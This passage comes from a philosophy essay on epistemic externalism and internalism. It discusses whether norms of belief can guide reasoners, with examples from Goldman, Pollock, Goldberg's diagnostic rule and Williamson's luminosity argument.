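Goldman answered that they should start with the unchosen habits that stop the regress of rules, and that they have no alternative. When the habits lead them to adopt a procedure, they should use it alongside the habits it has not replaced and keep looking for improvements. He quoted the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who said that inquiry has to start from "the very state of mind in which you actually find yourself". A creature that develops this way has beliefs, and some idea of truth and falsity, before it has any notion of a justified belief.

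He also pointed out that a reasoner can do well without finding the best procedure. Two procedures may share most of their instructions, so a person who follows a slightly inferior one will usually form the same beliefs as someone who follows the best one. And people can often recognize a bad pattern of reasoning without knowing the best one, just as they can tell that an act is legal without being able to recite the whole criminal code.

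This is a good reply to the charge that an externalist leaves people with nothing to do, but it gives less assurance that they will improve. Goldman's creature improves only because it can see when its predictions fail. The demon's victim in the first section would never see her mistakes, and neither would someone whose errors concern events that left no trace. A procedure can also share most of its instructions with the best one and still produce different results, since a single bad instruction, such as always trusting a certain newspaper, might affect thousands of beliefs.

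A case that Goldman credits to Holly Smith shows that good reasoning can lead someone away from the right procedure. Suppose a woman follows the right procedure and concludes that a different one is right. This belief is false but justified. She then follows the second procedure and comes to believe something that the first forbids. She seems to have done everything properly, yet on Goldman's account her new belief is unjustified. He accepted this result and denied that a person who is justified in thinking a belief justified must be justified in holding it.

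### Living by one's own standards

Richard Foley would judge her more kindly. In *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, Alston (1989) quotes Foley's initial conception, that a rational person pursues his goals in a way he would believe to be effective if he reflected carefully. In a later book, quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, Foley describes rationality as "making oneself invulnerable to intellectual self-criticism to the extent possible". He accepts that a brain in a vat, whose opinions are nearly all wrong, could be rational in this sense.

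Foley's view appeals to what people would think on reflection, so it avoids some of the problems with requiring only that a person believe in her procedure. It applies to people who have never thought about procedures, and most people would, on careful reflection, reject a method they had dreamed up. But a thoughtful person who trusts revelation might go on trusting it after any amount of reflection. Foley sees the difficulty. According to lecture notes from UC Davis on his essay *What Am I to Believe?*, he answers that one should conform to one's own deepest intellectual standards, but admits that this is not very satisfying. Someone who asks what to believe will want to know whether her standards are good ones.

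Goldman considered a similar problem, in which two men have the same evidence about a scientific hypothesis. One lives in an early society without experimental or statistical methods, and the procedure he thinks best leads him to accept the hypothesis. The other has modern training, and his procedure leads him to reject it. Goldman leaned towards saying that the first man has an excuse but is not justified, rather than that each man is justified by his own standards. Foley could call both men rational, and his account gives each of them guidance he can follow. But neither man could use that account to discover that the other's method was better, even if it was.

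### Whether there is a right procedure

The argument so far has assumed that some procedure is correct. In *Epistemology without metaphysics*, Hartry Field denies that norms for belief are correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He thinks some norms are better than others, but only relative to a goal, and he doubts that there is a best one.

Field points out that such a view does not imply that all norms are equally good, though critics often take it to. Suppose we cannot rank a cautious norm against an adventurous one, and we then improve the adventurous norm so that it leads to fewer mistakes. The improved version is better than the original, but we may still be unable to rank it against the cautious norm. If being unable to rank two norms meant that they were equally good, the original and improved versions would both be as good as the cautious norm, and therefore as good as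 each other, which they are not.

Goldman's own account gives Field some support, because it leaves the weights of truth and error open, and "the optimal procedure" has no definite meaning until someone sets them. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses *c* points, believing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% if an error loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3, and 90% if it loses 9. Two people who both think a proposition is 80% likely might therefore differ about whether to believe it, without either having overlooked anything about the world.

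An externalist can concede this without giving up much. Once the weights are fixed, which procedure does best is a question of fact. And a procedure that leads to more true beliefs and fewer false ones than another is better whatever the weights are, as long as true beliefs count in its favor and false ones count against it.

### Weatherson's regress

Weatherson (2019) defends a much stronger externalism, on which it matters that people live up to the correct principles but not that they live up to their own. Russell (2020) reports in *Normative Externalism*, a review of the book, that Weatherson's main example is Robespierre, who followed his principles and sent large numbers of people to the guillotine. An internalist might say that people should follow only principles it is rational for them to accept. Weatherson replies that if "rational" means fitting a person's other opinions, a consistent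 fanatic may meet this standard, and if it means really supported by the evidence, whatever the person thinks, the standard is already externalist.

Weatherson also argues from a regress. Suppose someone is unsure which principle is correct, and we advise her to follow the one she thinks most probable. That advice is also a principle, and if she is unsure about it, she needs another to deal with that doubt, and so on. The regress can end only with a principle that applies to her whatever she thinks of it. If we have to accept such a principle somewhere, he would hold her to the correct principles about action and belief from the start.

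The first part of this argument seems right, and it applies to the internalist conditions that Goldman considered. Even someone who says that a procedure is right for anyone who believes it to be optimal means that condition to apply to people who have never heard of it or who reject it. But the argument doesn't show which principle must apply to everyone regardless of their opinions. The only such principle might be Foley's, that people should live up to their own deepest standards, and those standards would then settle everything else.

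Weatherson holds that a person with a rational attitude towards a proposition need not change it unless she gets new evidence bearing on it. This principle has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. In one of his examples, Danail, whom Milica knows to be reliable, tells her that he saw a friend at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson says that she should stay as confident as before, because she has learned nothing about the friend and nothing to suggest that Danail is unreliable. Russell thinks that she should become less confident, because she can no longer trust her own assessment of good evidence.

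Russell has the stronger argument here, and Goldman's kind of externalist can agree with him. People who have taken such a drug would presumably make fewer mistakes if they trusted their conclusions less, so if we judge procedures by their results, the right one would have Milica lower her confidence. Externalists can hold that external facts determine which procedure is right and still think that the procedure should take account of evidence about one's own faults.

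Russell also complains that Weatherson's view offers no guidance. In another of the book's examples, pranksters threaten to play a prank on a hundred people unless Zania plays one on Vicky. Zania wonders whether this would use Vicky as a mere means. Weatherson says that she should play the prank if consequentialism is true and should not if the opposing moral theory is true, and that there is nothing more to say. Russell suggests "do the best you can" instead, but he recognizes that this may not offer guidance either.

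### A tested rule

External standards look more useful when someone has tested procedures and published the results. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, give the example of a rule that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1965. It uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of scores, to decide whether a psychiatric patient is psychotic or neurotic:

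*x* = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

L is a scale for checking whether patients present themselves too favourably. The others are scales for paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for a condition marked by anxiety and obsession. If *x* is below 45, the diagnosis is neurosis, and otherwise it is psychosis. A patient who scored 50 on L, 70 for paranoia, 75 for schizophrenia, 65 for hysteria and 70 for psychasthenia would have an *x* of 60, so the rule would classify them as psychotic.

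*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg 1970) describes the data. Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. He had 29 clinical psychologists, 13 experienced ones with doctorates and 16 students, judge each patient from the profile alone. According to Bishop and Trout, the rule was right about 70% of the patients, while the psychologists' scores ranged from 55% to 67%. The experienced psychologists did no better than the students. Since 47% of the patients were psychotic, someone who answered "neurotic" every time would have been right about 53% of them. The rule's lead over the best psychologist is small, about 26 patients out of 861, but applying the rule takes only a minute of arithmetic.

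The rule was more accurate than the psychologists overall, but not in every group of patients. Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between each set of judgments and the actual diagnoses. Over all the patients, this was 0.44 for the rule, 0.39 for the best psychologist and 0.28 for the typical one. In the seven groups of patients, the rule's correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. It beat the typical psychologist in six groups, but in three groups the most accurate psychologist beat the rule. Their advantage would be hard to exploit in practice, because the most accurate psychologist was not the same person from group to group.

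Statistical rules have done well on many other tasks. A meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that clinicians were substantially more accurate than mechanical methods in only 6% to 16% of studies. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that in the medical exceptions they knew of, the doctors had more information than the formula, for example from examining the patient.

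Bishop and Trout conclude that psychologists ought to use Goldberg's rule for initial diagnoses from these profiles. More generally, they want epistemologists to start from research like this, which compares ways of reasoning by their reliability and ease of use. Bishop and Trout (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism*, call the resulting theory strategic reliabilism. It holds that excellent reasoning is efficient and robustly reliable in reaching true beliefs about significant matters. Buckareff (2009), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, objects that the theory is incomplete and cannot address many of epistemology's central questions. The theory also does not remove the dependence on goals that Field describes. The hit rates show which method is right more often, but a hospital that thought it much worse to miss a psychosis than to diagnose one wrongly might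 want a different cutoff.

Goldberg's rule still shows that people can use a procedure whose merit depends on facts outside their minds. A psychologist can read five numbers from a page and add them up without knowing why the rule works. The researchers who tested it relied on hospital diagnoses, records and ordinary arithmetic, so they did not start from a neutral standpoint either.

An internalist could point out that before the rule was published in 1965, it would have been just as accurate on these profiles, but a psychologist would have had no reason to pick it over countless other sums of scores. That is a fair point about when she ought to adopt the rule. But the evidence she gained from its publication is useful because it shows how often the rule is right, and therefore that the rule meets an external standard.

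People who have a good rule may not follow it. Dawes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for these diagnoses and let them try to improve on it. Their judgments were less accurate than the rule alone. In a similar study about baseball, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen told people, correctly, that when two non-pitchers were candidates for an annual award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had applied it every time.

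## What it is for a norm to guide a reasoner

Someone who had never heard of the rule about baseball awards might still pick the player from the higher-placed team every time, perhaps because he likes successful clubs. His predictions would comply with the rule, but the rule would not have guided him. Hughes makes the same point in *Epistemology Without Guidance* with a dietary law from Leviticus, which forbids eating any animal that parts the hoof but does not chew the cud. A diner who orders salmon instead of pork complies with this law, but if she has never heard of it or does not care about it, her compliance is a coincidence.

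A norm guides a reasoner when it directs what the reasoner does, as opposed to the reasoner merely happening to comply. Philosophers who say that norms of belief must guide us mean different things by this, and much of the dispute about externalism depends on what they mean. We can compare their accounts using two norms for the person with the gauge. The soundness norm is "believe the reading if and only if the gauge is sound today", and the needle norm is "believe whatever the needle shows".

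### Four senses of guidance

On the most literal account, a person follows a norm by deducing what to do from it. Glüer and Wikforss say in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity* that a guiding rule has the form "do X when in conditions C". The person must accept the rule and have a belief about whether C holds, and accepting the rule must help explain what she does. The reasoner can easily follow the needle norm this way. She sees that the needle is past halfway and concludes that she should believe the tank is more than half full. With the soundness norm, she knows the rule but not whether its condition holds. She could assume every day that it does, but then she would break the norm on stuck days.

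A person can also make the right deduction without acting on it. The diner might work out what the law requires and then order the salmon only because it is cheaper. On an account that Hughes calls "motivating norms", a norm that requires an act guides someone only if she does it at least partly for the reason that the norm requires it. Hughes adds John Hyman's thesis that a fact can be a person's reason only if she knows it. He once opened a bedroom door at a party, mistook a stuffed toy on the bed for a panther, and slammed the door. If a real panther had been hiding under the bed, his belief that there was a panther in the room would have been true, but the real panther would still not have been his reason for slamming the door, because he did not know about it.

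The soundness norm also fails to guide the reasoner on days when the gauge is sound. She believes the reading on those days, as the norm requires, but she does not know that the gauge is sound, so its soundness is not her reason for believing it.

On a looser version of this account, she need only believe that the norm requires the act. If she believes every day that the gauge is sound, the soundness norm then guides her every day, and when the gauge is stuck, that guidance leads her to violate the norm. Hughes thinks that anyone who counts a true belief short of knowledge as enough for guidance must also count a false one, since in both cases the person is responding to her own idea of what the norm requires. This may be right about her motives, but guidance of this kind is not much use to her.

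Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, based his account on learned skills. Someone learning to ride a bicycle is told to turn the handlebars to the right when the bicycle leans right. With practice she does it without thinking. Pollock held that the norm still guides her, because it describes a plan she has internalized and now follows automatically. The reasoner could internalize the needle norm in the same way, but not the soundness norm, because practice cannot teach her to respond to a difference she cannot detect.

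Finally, a person may respond competently to reasons without having any norm in mind. On a reason-responsive account of guidance, a norm that counts some fact as a reason for a belief guides her if she is in a position to know the fact and her belief comes from a disposition to hold it when the fact is a reason for it and to give it up otherwise. A fairly good test is what she would have believed if the fact had been different. An optimist who thinks the tank is more than half full whatever the needle shows fails this test, even when the needle is above the halfway mark. The reasoner passes it for the needle norm but fails it for the soundness norm, since she would still believe the reading if the gauge were stuck.

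Hughes discusses a more generous version. In his example, thieves try to steal a Brueghel from a church, but the police have secretly replaced it with a replica, so the thieves are wrong to think that they have a Brueghel. In normal circumstances they would believe this only if it were true, so perhaps the norm of believing only truths has guided them. By that standard the soundness norm might guide the reasoner too, since in normal circumstances she believes the reading only when the gauge is sound. But that is only because the gauge is always sound in those circumstances. This version is too generous because it credits her with following a norm whose condition has no effect on her. A norm with an undetectable condition cannot guide a reasoner in any of the four senses, unless we loosen them enough to count people who are simply mistaken as guided.

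### Pollock's argument for internal inputs

Pollock thought his account of guidance refuted reliabilism. He first rejected the idea that people consult norms of belief the way naval officers consult their regulations. Consulting norms this way would start a regress like the one about rules of thumb. Before someone could infer that a thing is red from its looking red, she would need justified beliefs that her norms allow this inference and that the thing looks red to her.

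He also considered whether norms might serve only to criticize reasoning afterwards. A friend of his had driven off towards Albuquerque in what turned out to be a snowstorm. He wondered whether she had taken a coat, found himself thinking that she must have, and then realized that this was wishful thinking. If norms applied only after the fact, the later reasoning might include more wishful thinking, which could approve the earlier lot. Pollock concluded that norms must guide reasoning while it is going on. His argument against externalism then runs as follows:

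1. Norms of belief guide a person's reasoning as she reasons.
2. They can do this only if her nervous system follows them automatically, because she has internalized them or was born with them.
3. Her nervous system can follow a norm automatically only if it has direct access to the norm's triggering condition, which means that she need not first judge whether the condition holds.
4. It has no direct access to whether a process is reliable.
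5. So nobody can reason by a norm whose triggering condition is reliability.

By this standard, even the cycling norm needs rewriting. The rider's brain has no direct access to the angle of the bicycle, so she actually learns to turn the handlebars when she has certain balance sensations or thinks that the bicycle is leaning. Similarly, a person could learn to make an inference only when she thinks it reliable, but that norm has an internal trigger. The argument also rules out theories on which justification depends on objective probability, or on how well a belief fits with everything else the person believes.

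Many externalists, like Goldman, never meant their norms to guide anyone. Pollock answered them by comparing epistemic and prudential norms. If Helen has good evidence that her father is Jack the Ripper but would be crushed if she believed it, then epistemically she should believe it and prudentially she should not, and these verdicts do not compete. He allowed that external norms might likewise have some use in judging other people's beliefs, but he thought that epistemology traditionally asks what to believe and that only guiding norms can answer this. The two sides disagree here mainly about which question matters.

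A more serious objection is that Pollock gives no good reason for thinking guiding norms must be internal, and that an argument strong enough to exclude every external norm would exclude every plausible norm. For example, one of his own norms permits someone to believe something is red if it looks red to her and she has no reason to think otherwise. Whether she has such a reason depends on everything else she believes, and Pollock rejected theories that rely on a belief's relation to everything else the person believes. He could answer that the routine forms the belief by default and withdraws it if a contrary reason comes to mind. But a person can have a contrary reason that does not come to mind, so the routine would only approximate the norm. If an approximation is good enough here, it should also be good enough for the cyclist, whose sensations track the bicycle's lean closely enough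 for us to say that she responds to it.

This objection refutes the claim that all guiding norms take internal inputs, but it does not show that the soundness norm can guide a reasoner. Unlike the cyclist, who feels a difference when the bicycle leans, the reasoner notices nothing when the needle sticks.

Pollock also rejected the more modest externalism that Goldman favoured, on which norms take internal inputs but are judged by their reliability. If this view means that people should change how they reason when they discover that a method is unreliable, Pollock thought that their norms already require it. Someone who learns that colour vision is poor in dim light should stop relying on it there, and someone who finds that her clairvoyant visions are accurate may begin to rely on them. Both are ordinary uses of induction. If the view means that people should change how they reason whether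 or not they know that a method is unreliable, no one could follow that advice.

This is a fair criticism of externalism as a source of advice, but it leaves open whether the norms people start with are any good. Pollock thought they must be, because the norms a person uses determine what concepts she has. Two people who reason by different norms have different concepts, so their norms cannot conflict. Alvin Plantinga, in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, objected with the case of Paul, who has a brain lesion from radioactive fallout. When Paul seems to hear church bells, he believes that whatever is causing the experience is orange. He conforms to his norms, but even if the thing happens to be orange, he does not come close to knowing that it is. Pollock would have to say that Paul has acquired a new concept and is using it correctly, which is hard to accept. It is much more natural to say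 that Paul's routine is bad because things that sound like church bells are seldom orange, which is a fact about the world outside his mind.

### From guidance to access

*Internalism Exposed* (Goldman, 1999) examines another argument from guidance to internalism. Philosophers who think of justification as doing one's duty often add that the duty must guide the believer, a view Goldman called the "guidance-deontological" conception ("deontological" means having to do with duty). Its defenders reason that a norm can guide someone only if she can know the facts that would justify her belief. They hold that this knowledge must be direct, and that the only facts she can know directly are internal. *Action Guidance, Accessibility, and Subjective Permission* (Blumberg and Fritz, 2024) describes a similar assumption in ethics, that a concept can guide people's actions only if it is accessible to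 them.

As Glüer and Wikforss explain, Goldman questioned why the knowledge had to be direct. If it need not be, facts outside the reasoner's mind can qualify, such as the position of the needle, which she can know by looking. This seems right, and it means that a demand for guidance need not lead to internalism. Relaxing the requirement helps less with standards that depend on hidden facts, since the reasoner still can't know whether the gauge is sound until the mechanic arrives.

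In *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification*, Ram Neta replied that Goldman's argument fails and that anyone who accepts the guidance-deontological conception must accept that justifying facts are accessible to the believer. An externalist could grant this and reject the conception. In *Externalism Explained*, Littlejohn keeps the idea of duty but not the internalism. He holds that justified beliefs conform to norms about what we should believe, and that what we should believe depends on what we can know, whether or not the relevant facts are internal.

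Glüer and Wikforss think the conception is mistaken anyway. To follow a rule about her own evidence, a person would need beliefs about her beliefs, so small children would have no justified beliefs. The rule also seems unnecessary. If you ask someone why she thinks there is beer in the fridge, "I looked" is a good answer, and it would be odd to wait to call her justified until we knew whether she was following a rule. Some philosophers say she follows the rule implicitly, but Glüer and Wikforss doubt that anyone can explain this while preserving the difference between following a rule and merely complying with it. The reason-responsive test does separate the competent reasoner from the optimist, though neither consults a rule. But it detects sensitivity to the needle, which the competent reasoner could have without accepting any rule about needles, so it gives Glüer and Wikforss's view some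 support.

Internalists continue to defend their position. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, defends internalism about norms against critics who include Srinivasan and Weatherson.

### Needing a belief before one can be guided

Glüer and Wikforss have also argued that one popular norm could never guide anybody. Many philosophers think that belief is subject to a truth norm, which permits or requires a person to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. Applied to the tank, their "no-guidance" argument is:

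1. A genuine norm must be able to guide.
2. To be guided by a norm of the form "do X when C", a person must first form a belief about whether C holds.
3. When she is considering whether to believe that the tank is more than half full, the truth norm's C is that the tank is more than half full.
4. So she must already have a belief about the tank before the norm can guide her about what to believe about the tank.
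5. So the truth norm cannot guide her, and it is not a genuine norm.

The soundness norm avoids this circle because its condition concerns the gauge, not the tank. But to follow this norm, the reasoner would first need a belief about the gauge. If she can properly form a belief only by following a norm, she would need another belief about that norm's condition, and so on without end, so no norm could begin to guide her.

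Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied in *The No Guidance Argument* (2013) that this takes too narrow a view of how norms influence people. He compared the truth norm with a rule to believe whatever is pleasant to believe. Someone who adopted the pleasure rule would approach the question about the tank by considering which answer would cheer her up, while someone who adopted the truth norm would check the gauge or use a dipstick. Glüer and Wikforss answered that this sort of influence is too broad to count as guidance by a norm.

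Hughes describes such cases as indirect guidance. A person can pursue truth by following a more usable norm, such as believing only what her evidence indicates is true. This is like the way a criterion can help someone choose a decision procedure. The truth norm can explain why she follows the needle norm and not the pleasure rule, although she still has to look at the needle to find out what to believe. Even if this is too broad to count as guidance, the truth norm still affects her inquiries.

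People who ask themselves whether to believe something usually go straight to asking whether it is true, and defenders of the truth norm say that the norm explains this. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief* that it does not, and that this failure undermines the most plausible account of how the norm guides belief. Their objection would not affect norms about evidence.

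Some psychological evidence also suggests that people rarely form beliefs by applying norms. In experiments published in 1993, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues distracted some participants while they were judging statements. These participants were much worse than the others at rejecting false statements but almost as good at accepting true ones, as one would expect if people automatically believe what they read and need effort to reject it. Critics have questioned whether agreeing with a statement in an experiment shows that someone believes it. But if the interpretation is roughly right, people acquire most of their beliefs before they could have consulted a norm, and norms that work by deduction could guide them only when they revise those beliefs.

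### Boghossian's regress

Paul Boghossian found a regress in the deduction itself. He considered the rule that one should answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. A person who follows this rule by deduction notes that an email calls for an answer and infers that she should answer it now. But if inferring is also following a rule, she is following something like "given the rule 'do X when C', and given C, do X". If she can follow that rule only by making another inference, she needs another rule for that inference, and so on without end, so she can never follow the original rule.

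Pollock's regress came from the need for justified beliefs about one's norms. Boghossian's arises even for someone who has all the beliefs she needs, because she still has to infer a conclusion from them. At some point she must simply draw the conclusion, much as Goldman's imaginary creature had to begin with habits it had not chosen. So deduction cannot be the most basic way norms guide people.

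Some philosophers have responded by looking for an account of inference that does not involve following rules. The reason-responsive account avoids the regress because it does not require an inference. It can also cover beliefs that people form automatically, since someone who automatically trusts what she sees may still be disposed to stop trusting it when she learns that the lighting is poor.

Defenders of this account say that it allows the truth norm to guide us. The fact that the tank is more than half full is a reason to believe that it is, and a person can be disposed to respond to that fact. But they add that she must be in a position to know it. With this condition, she may be guided by the more modest norm of believing what she is in a position to know, rather than by the truth norm.

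### Whether truth can guide through evidence

Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, and separately Philip Fox, argue that truth is the wrong sort of thing to guide belief. Their target is objectivism, the view that what a person ought to do or believe depends on the facts, which Feldman took in cases like Jill's. Perspectivists hold that it depends on the person's knowledge or evidence. Whiting's *Guided by the Truth* illustrates the difference with Franklin, who asks Sally for a peanut. Franklin is allergic to peanuts, but has assured Sally that he has no allergies, and she has no reason to doubt him. An objectivist is likely to say that she ought not to give him one, and a perspectivist that she may.

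An objectivist about belief will typically accept the truth norm. In simplified form, McHugh and Way argue:

1. Past sunsets give a person good reason to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not explain them.
2. Someone who reasons well from good reasons believes "permissibly", which means that she believes something because she may, and not merely that she may believe it.
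3. According to objectivism, what makes it permissible to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow is that it will.
4. But she believes this because of past sunsets, and not because the sun will rise tomorrow.
5. So if objectivism were true she would not believe permissibly, contrary to what follows from 1 and 2.

Whiting denies that only the truth of a belief can make it permissible. The truth norm gives an overall verdict, and evidence that establishes a proposition might also be enough to permit believing it. McHugh and Way reply that the evidence would be a much weaker reason than the truth. Acting on a weak reason when there is a strong one can be a fault, as when someone plays the piano because he enjoys it rather than because he promised to. Whiting answers that the pianist seems to care too little about his promise. Someone who believes on good evidence does not care too little about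 anything, because the only value at stake is truth and she is already pursuing it.

Whiting also denies that acting permissibly requires acting on whatever makes the act permissible. In his example, Marcie sees from Sherman's symptoms that he needs a life-saving medicine and gives it to him. For an objectivist, Sherman's need makes this permissible and the symptoms are only evidence of the need, but Marcie surely acts permissibly. McHugh and Way object that acting on evidence of a fact is not generally acting because of that fact. Spent matches may be evidence that the wood burned, but if I buy new matches because the old ones are spent, I am not buying them because the wood burned. Whiting replies that if acting permissibly requires such a close connection to what makes the act permissible, then people who reason well from good reasons do not always believe permissibly, and premise 2 is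 false.

Whiting has the stronger argument in this exchange. A baker who takes the bread out when the timer rings is following the instruction to bake it until it is done, even though the timer neither makes the bread done nor detects when it is. People follow most instructions about external things this way. But the timer has to work. If it has stopped, like the needle on days when it sticks, the baker may follow the same routine and burn the bread.

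Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, starts by assuming only that a normative theory can sometimes guide someone correctly, so objectivists can't complain that he is asking too much. For a theory to guide someone, Fox says, she must believe that some consideration is a decisive reason to act, and must believe this for a reason the theory supplies. For instance, a follower of Kant might believe that her promise is a decisive reason to play the piano because keeping it respects people's autonomy.

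Fox then assumes that if objectivism is true of action, it is also true of belief. He argues that objectivism about belief implies that the only reason to believe anything is that it is true. If so, the fact that keeping her promise respects autonomy cannot be the Kantian's reason for believing that the promise is decisive. The same would be true of any other theory, so no theory could ever guide anyone correctly.

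The crucial step is the claim that truth would be the only reason for belief. Fox supports it with the principle that a reason must be able to make a difference to what someone may do or believe. If it is raining, the truth norm permits a person to believe that it is raining whether the streets are wet or dry, so the state of the streets makes no difference. He adds that it should make sense to weigh reasons against each other, but nobody deliberates by weighing the fact that it is raining against the fact that the streets are dry.

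Whiting would reject the first principle. Wet streets count in favour of believing that it is raining, and they are a good premise to reason from, even if the truth norm permits the belief anyway. Even if we accept the principle, facts that explain why something is true make a difference to whether it is true, and so to whether one may believe it. The Kantian's reason is of this kind, because the fact that keeping the promise respects autonomy is supposed to explain why the promise is decisive. The facts that a medicine will save Sherman's life and that it will save a person's life are both reasons to give it to him, but adding them together would count the same thing twice. So two facts can both be reasons even if one can't weigh them together.

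These replies seem sufficient. An objectivist can say that truth determines which beliefs a person may hold and that she reasons from evidence. McHugh and Way's argument and Fox's do not show that an external condition can never guide belief. They also give objectivists no way to guide a person with misleading evidence, such as Sally.

### Whether guidance can decide between theories

Hughes concludes more generally that guidance is of no use in choosing between theories of what we ought to believe. He argues that no theory passes if people must always be able to know what it requires and do it, while every sane theory passes if a disposition to comply in normal circumstances is enough. He tests this on a view that looks especially unhelpful, which says that people ought to believe only truths and also ought to be rational. The thieves with the replica would be irrational not to believe that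 they have a Brueghel, but the belief is false, so on this view they both ought to believe it and ought not to. Hughes argues that even this view guides people no worse than its rivals do, and that we can't rule out reliabilism on grounds of guidance either.

As part of his case, Hughes argues that people cannot always tell whether they meet internalist norms either. Confirmation bias, hindsight bias and prejudice make many beliefs irrational, and people usually cannot detect these influences by introspection. Hughes quotes the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who observed that bad judgements, unlike bad food, don't smell. A person told to be rational may therefore be as unable to identify her irrational beliefs as her false ones.

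Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by saying that our reasons guide us, not facts about what norms require. On their view, only facts that a person knows can be reasons for her, and if she ought to do something, she must be able to do it for the very reasons that she ought to. This is supposed to rule out cases where someone could do what she ought only by being irrational and lucky. Hughes replies with an example of two women who each seem to see a red table. Grace's table is red, but Bella's is white and a hidden lamp makes it look red. Grace knows that there is a red table in front of her, which gives her an excellent reason to believe that there is a red table in the room. Bella has no such knowledge, so she may lack sufficient reason to believe that there is a red table in her room, even though it would be irrational for her not to believe it.

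Defenders of the view say that Bella does know how the table looks, and that this is reason enough. Hughes answers that the appearance of a red table is not always as strong a reason as the presence of one, so in some pairs of cases only the luckier person has enough reason to believe. This shows that limiting reasons to known facts does not guarantee that people can do what they ought by thinking well. Bella herself may still have sufficient reason, though, and a defender could set the amount of evidence needed for belief low enough to include her.

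Hughes is probably right that guidance cannot settle whether truth or rationality is the more fundamental aim. But people who want guidance are often choosing between particular rules, and guidance can help settle that choice. The reasoner doesn't have to decide which theory of justification is correct to learn that she can follow the needle norm but not the soundness norm. Whether internalist norms are generally easier to follow depends on how often people can detect the conditions that trigger them.

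## Whether any norm's conditions can always be detected

Internalists usually assume that people can detect the conditions in internalist norms because those conditions lie in their own minds. On this view, a reasoner who has no way to know that the gauge has stuck can still tell how the needle looks to her. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, which means roughly that they could come to know it just by considering the question. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that hardly any condition is luminous, including apparently obvious ones such as feeling cold and being in pain. If he is right, internalist norms may face the usual complaint against reliabilism, that people cannot always tell whether its conditions are met.

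### The cold morning

Williamson imagines someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. If dawn is at six, we can number the milliseconds of her morning from 0 to 21,600,000. She notices no change from one to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument with four premises:

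1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next moment.
3. She feels cold at moment 0.
4. She does not feel cold at moment 21,600,000.

These premises contradict each other, as we can see by going through the morning in order:

- Moment 0: she feels cold, so by luminosity she knows it, so by the margin premise she feels cold at moment 1.
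- Moment 1: she feels cold, so she knows it, so she feels cold at moment 2.
- Moment 2: the same two steps show that she feels cold at moment 3, and so on through the morning.
- Moment 21,600,000: she feels cold, although it is noon and she feels hot.

The last two premises just describe the story, so either luminosity or the margin premise is false. Williamson rejects luminosity. On his view, there is some point in the morning when she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

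The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must still be a heap. Some critics think it makes the same mistake. But the margin premise is that someone who knows she feels cold will still feel cold a millisecond later, not that anyone who feels cold will. Williamson supports it with a claim about knowledge known as safety, that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but what she sees is a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, at the last moment when the woman feels cold, she could easily have held the same belief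 a millisecond later, when it would have been false.

### Whether the feeling and the belief can come apart

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that safety alone does not support the margin premise. Safety excludes false beliefs in similar situations, and the woman may never have any, because she might stop believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold. We could rule this out by assuming that whenever she believes it at one moment, she still believes it at the next. But that assumption does lead to the heap paradox, since she believes it at dawn but not at noon.

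Srinivasan answers that we have to consider what the woman could easily have believed, as well as what she does believe. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Human beliefs generally depend on dispositions like this. So even if the woman happens to drop her belief at the right moment, she could easily have kept it a little longer, which makes her last true belief unsafe.

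The answer works only if a person can believe she feels cold when she does not, and Berker points out that many defenders of luminosity think this is impossible. They may hold that once a person has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, she believes she feels cold only if she actually does. Weatherson suggested an even closer link, that a single brain state might be both the feeling and the belief. If either view is right, the woman could not have kept the belief after the feeling stopped. Berker therefore concludes that Williamson assumes something his opponents deny.

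Williamson had anticipated this and offered a second version of the argument, which uses degrees of confidence. The woman's confidence that she feels cold can fall only slightly in a millisecond. So just after she stops feeling cold, she is still almost as confident, and her confidence is misplaced. Williamson holds that a belief is not knowledge if almost the same confidence would be misplaced in a very similar case.

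Berker tests this stricter requirement with an imaginary unit of felt cold, the freezon. The woman's feeling falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls with it from 1 to 0:

feeling in freezons = 100 × confidence − 50

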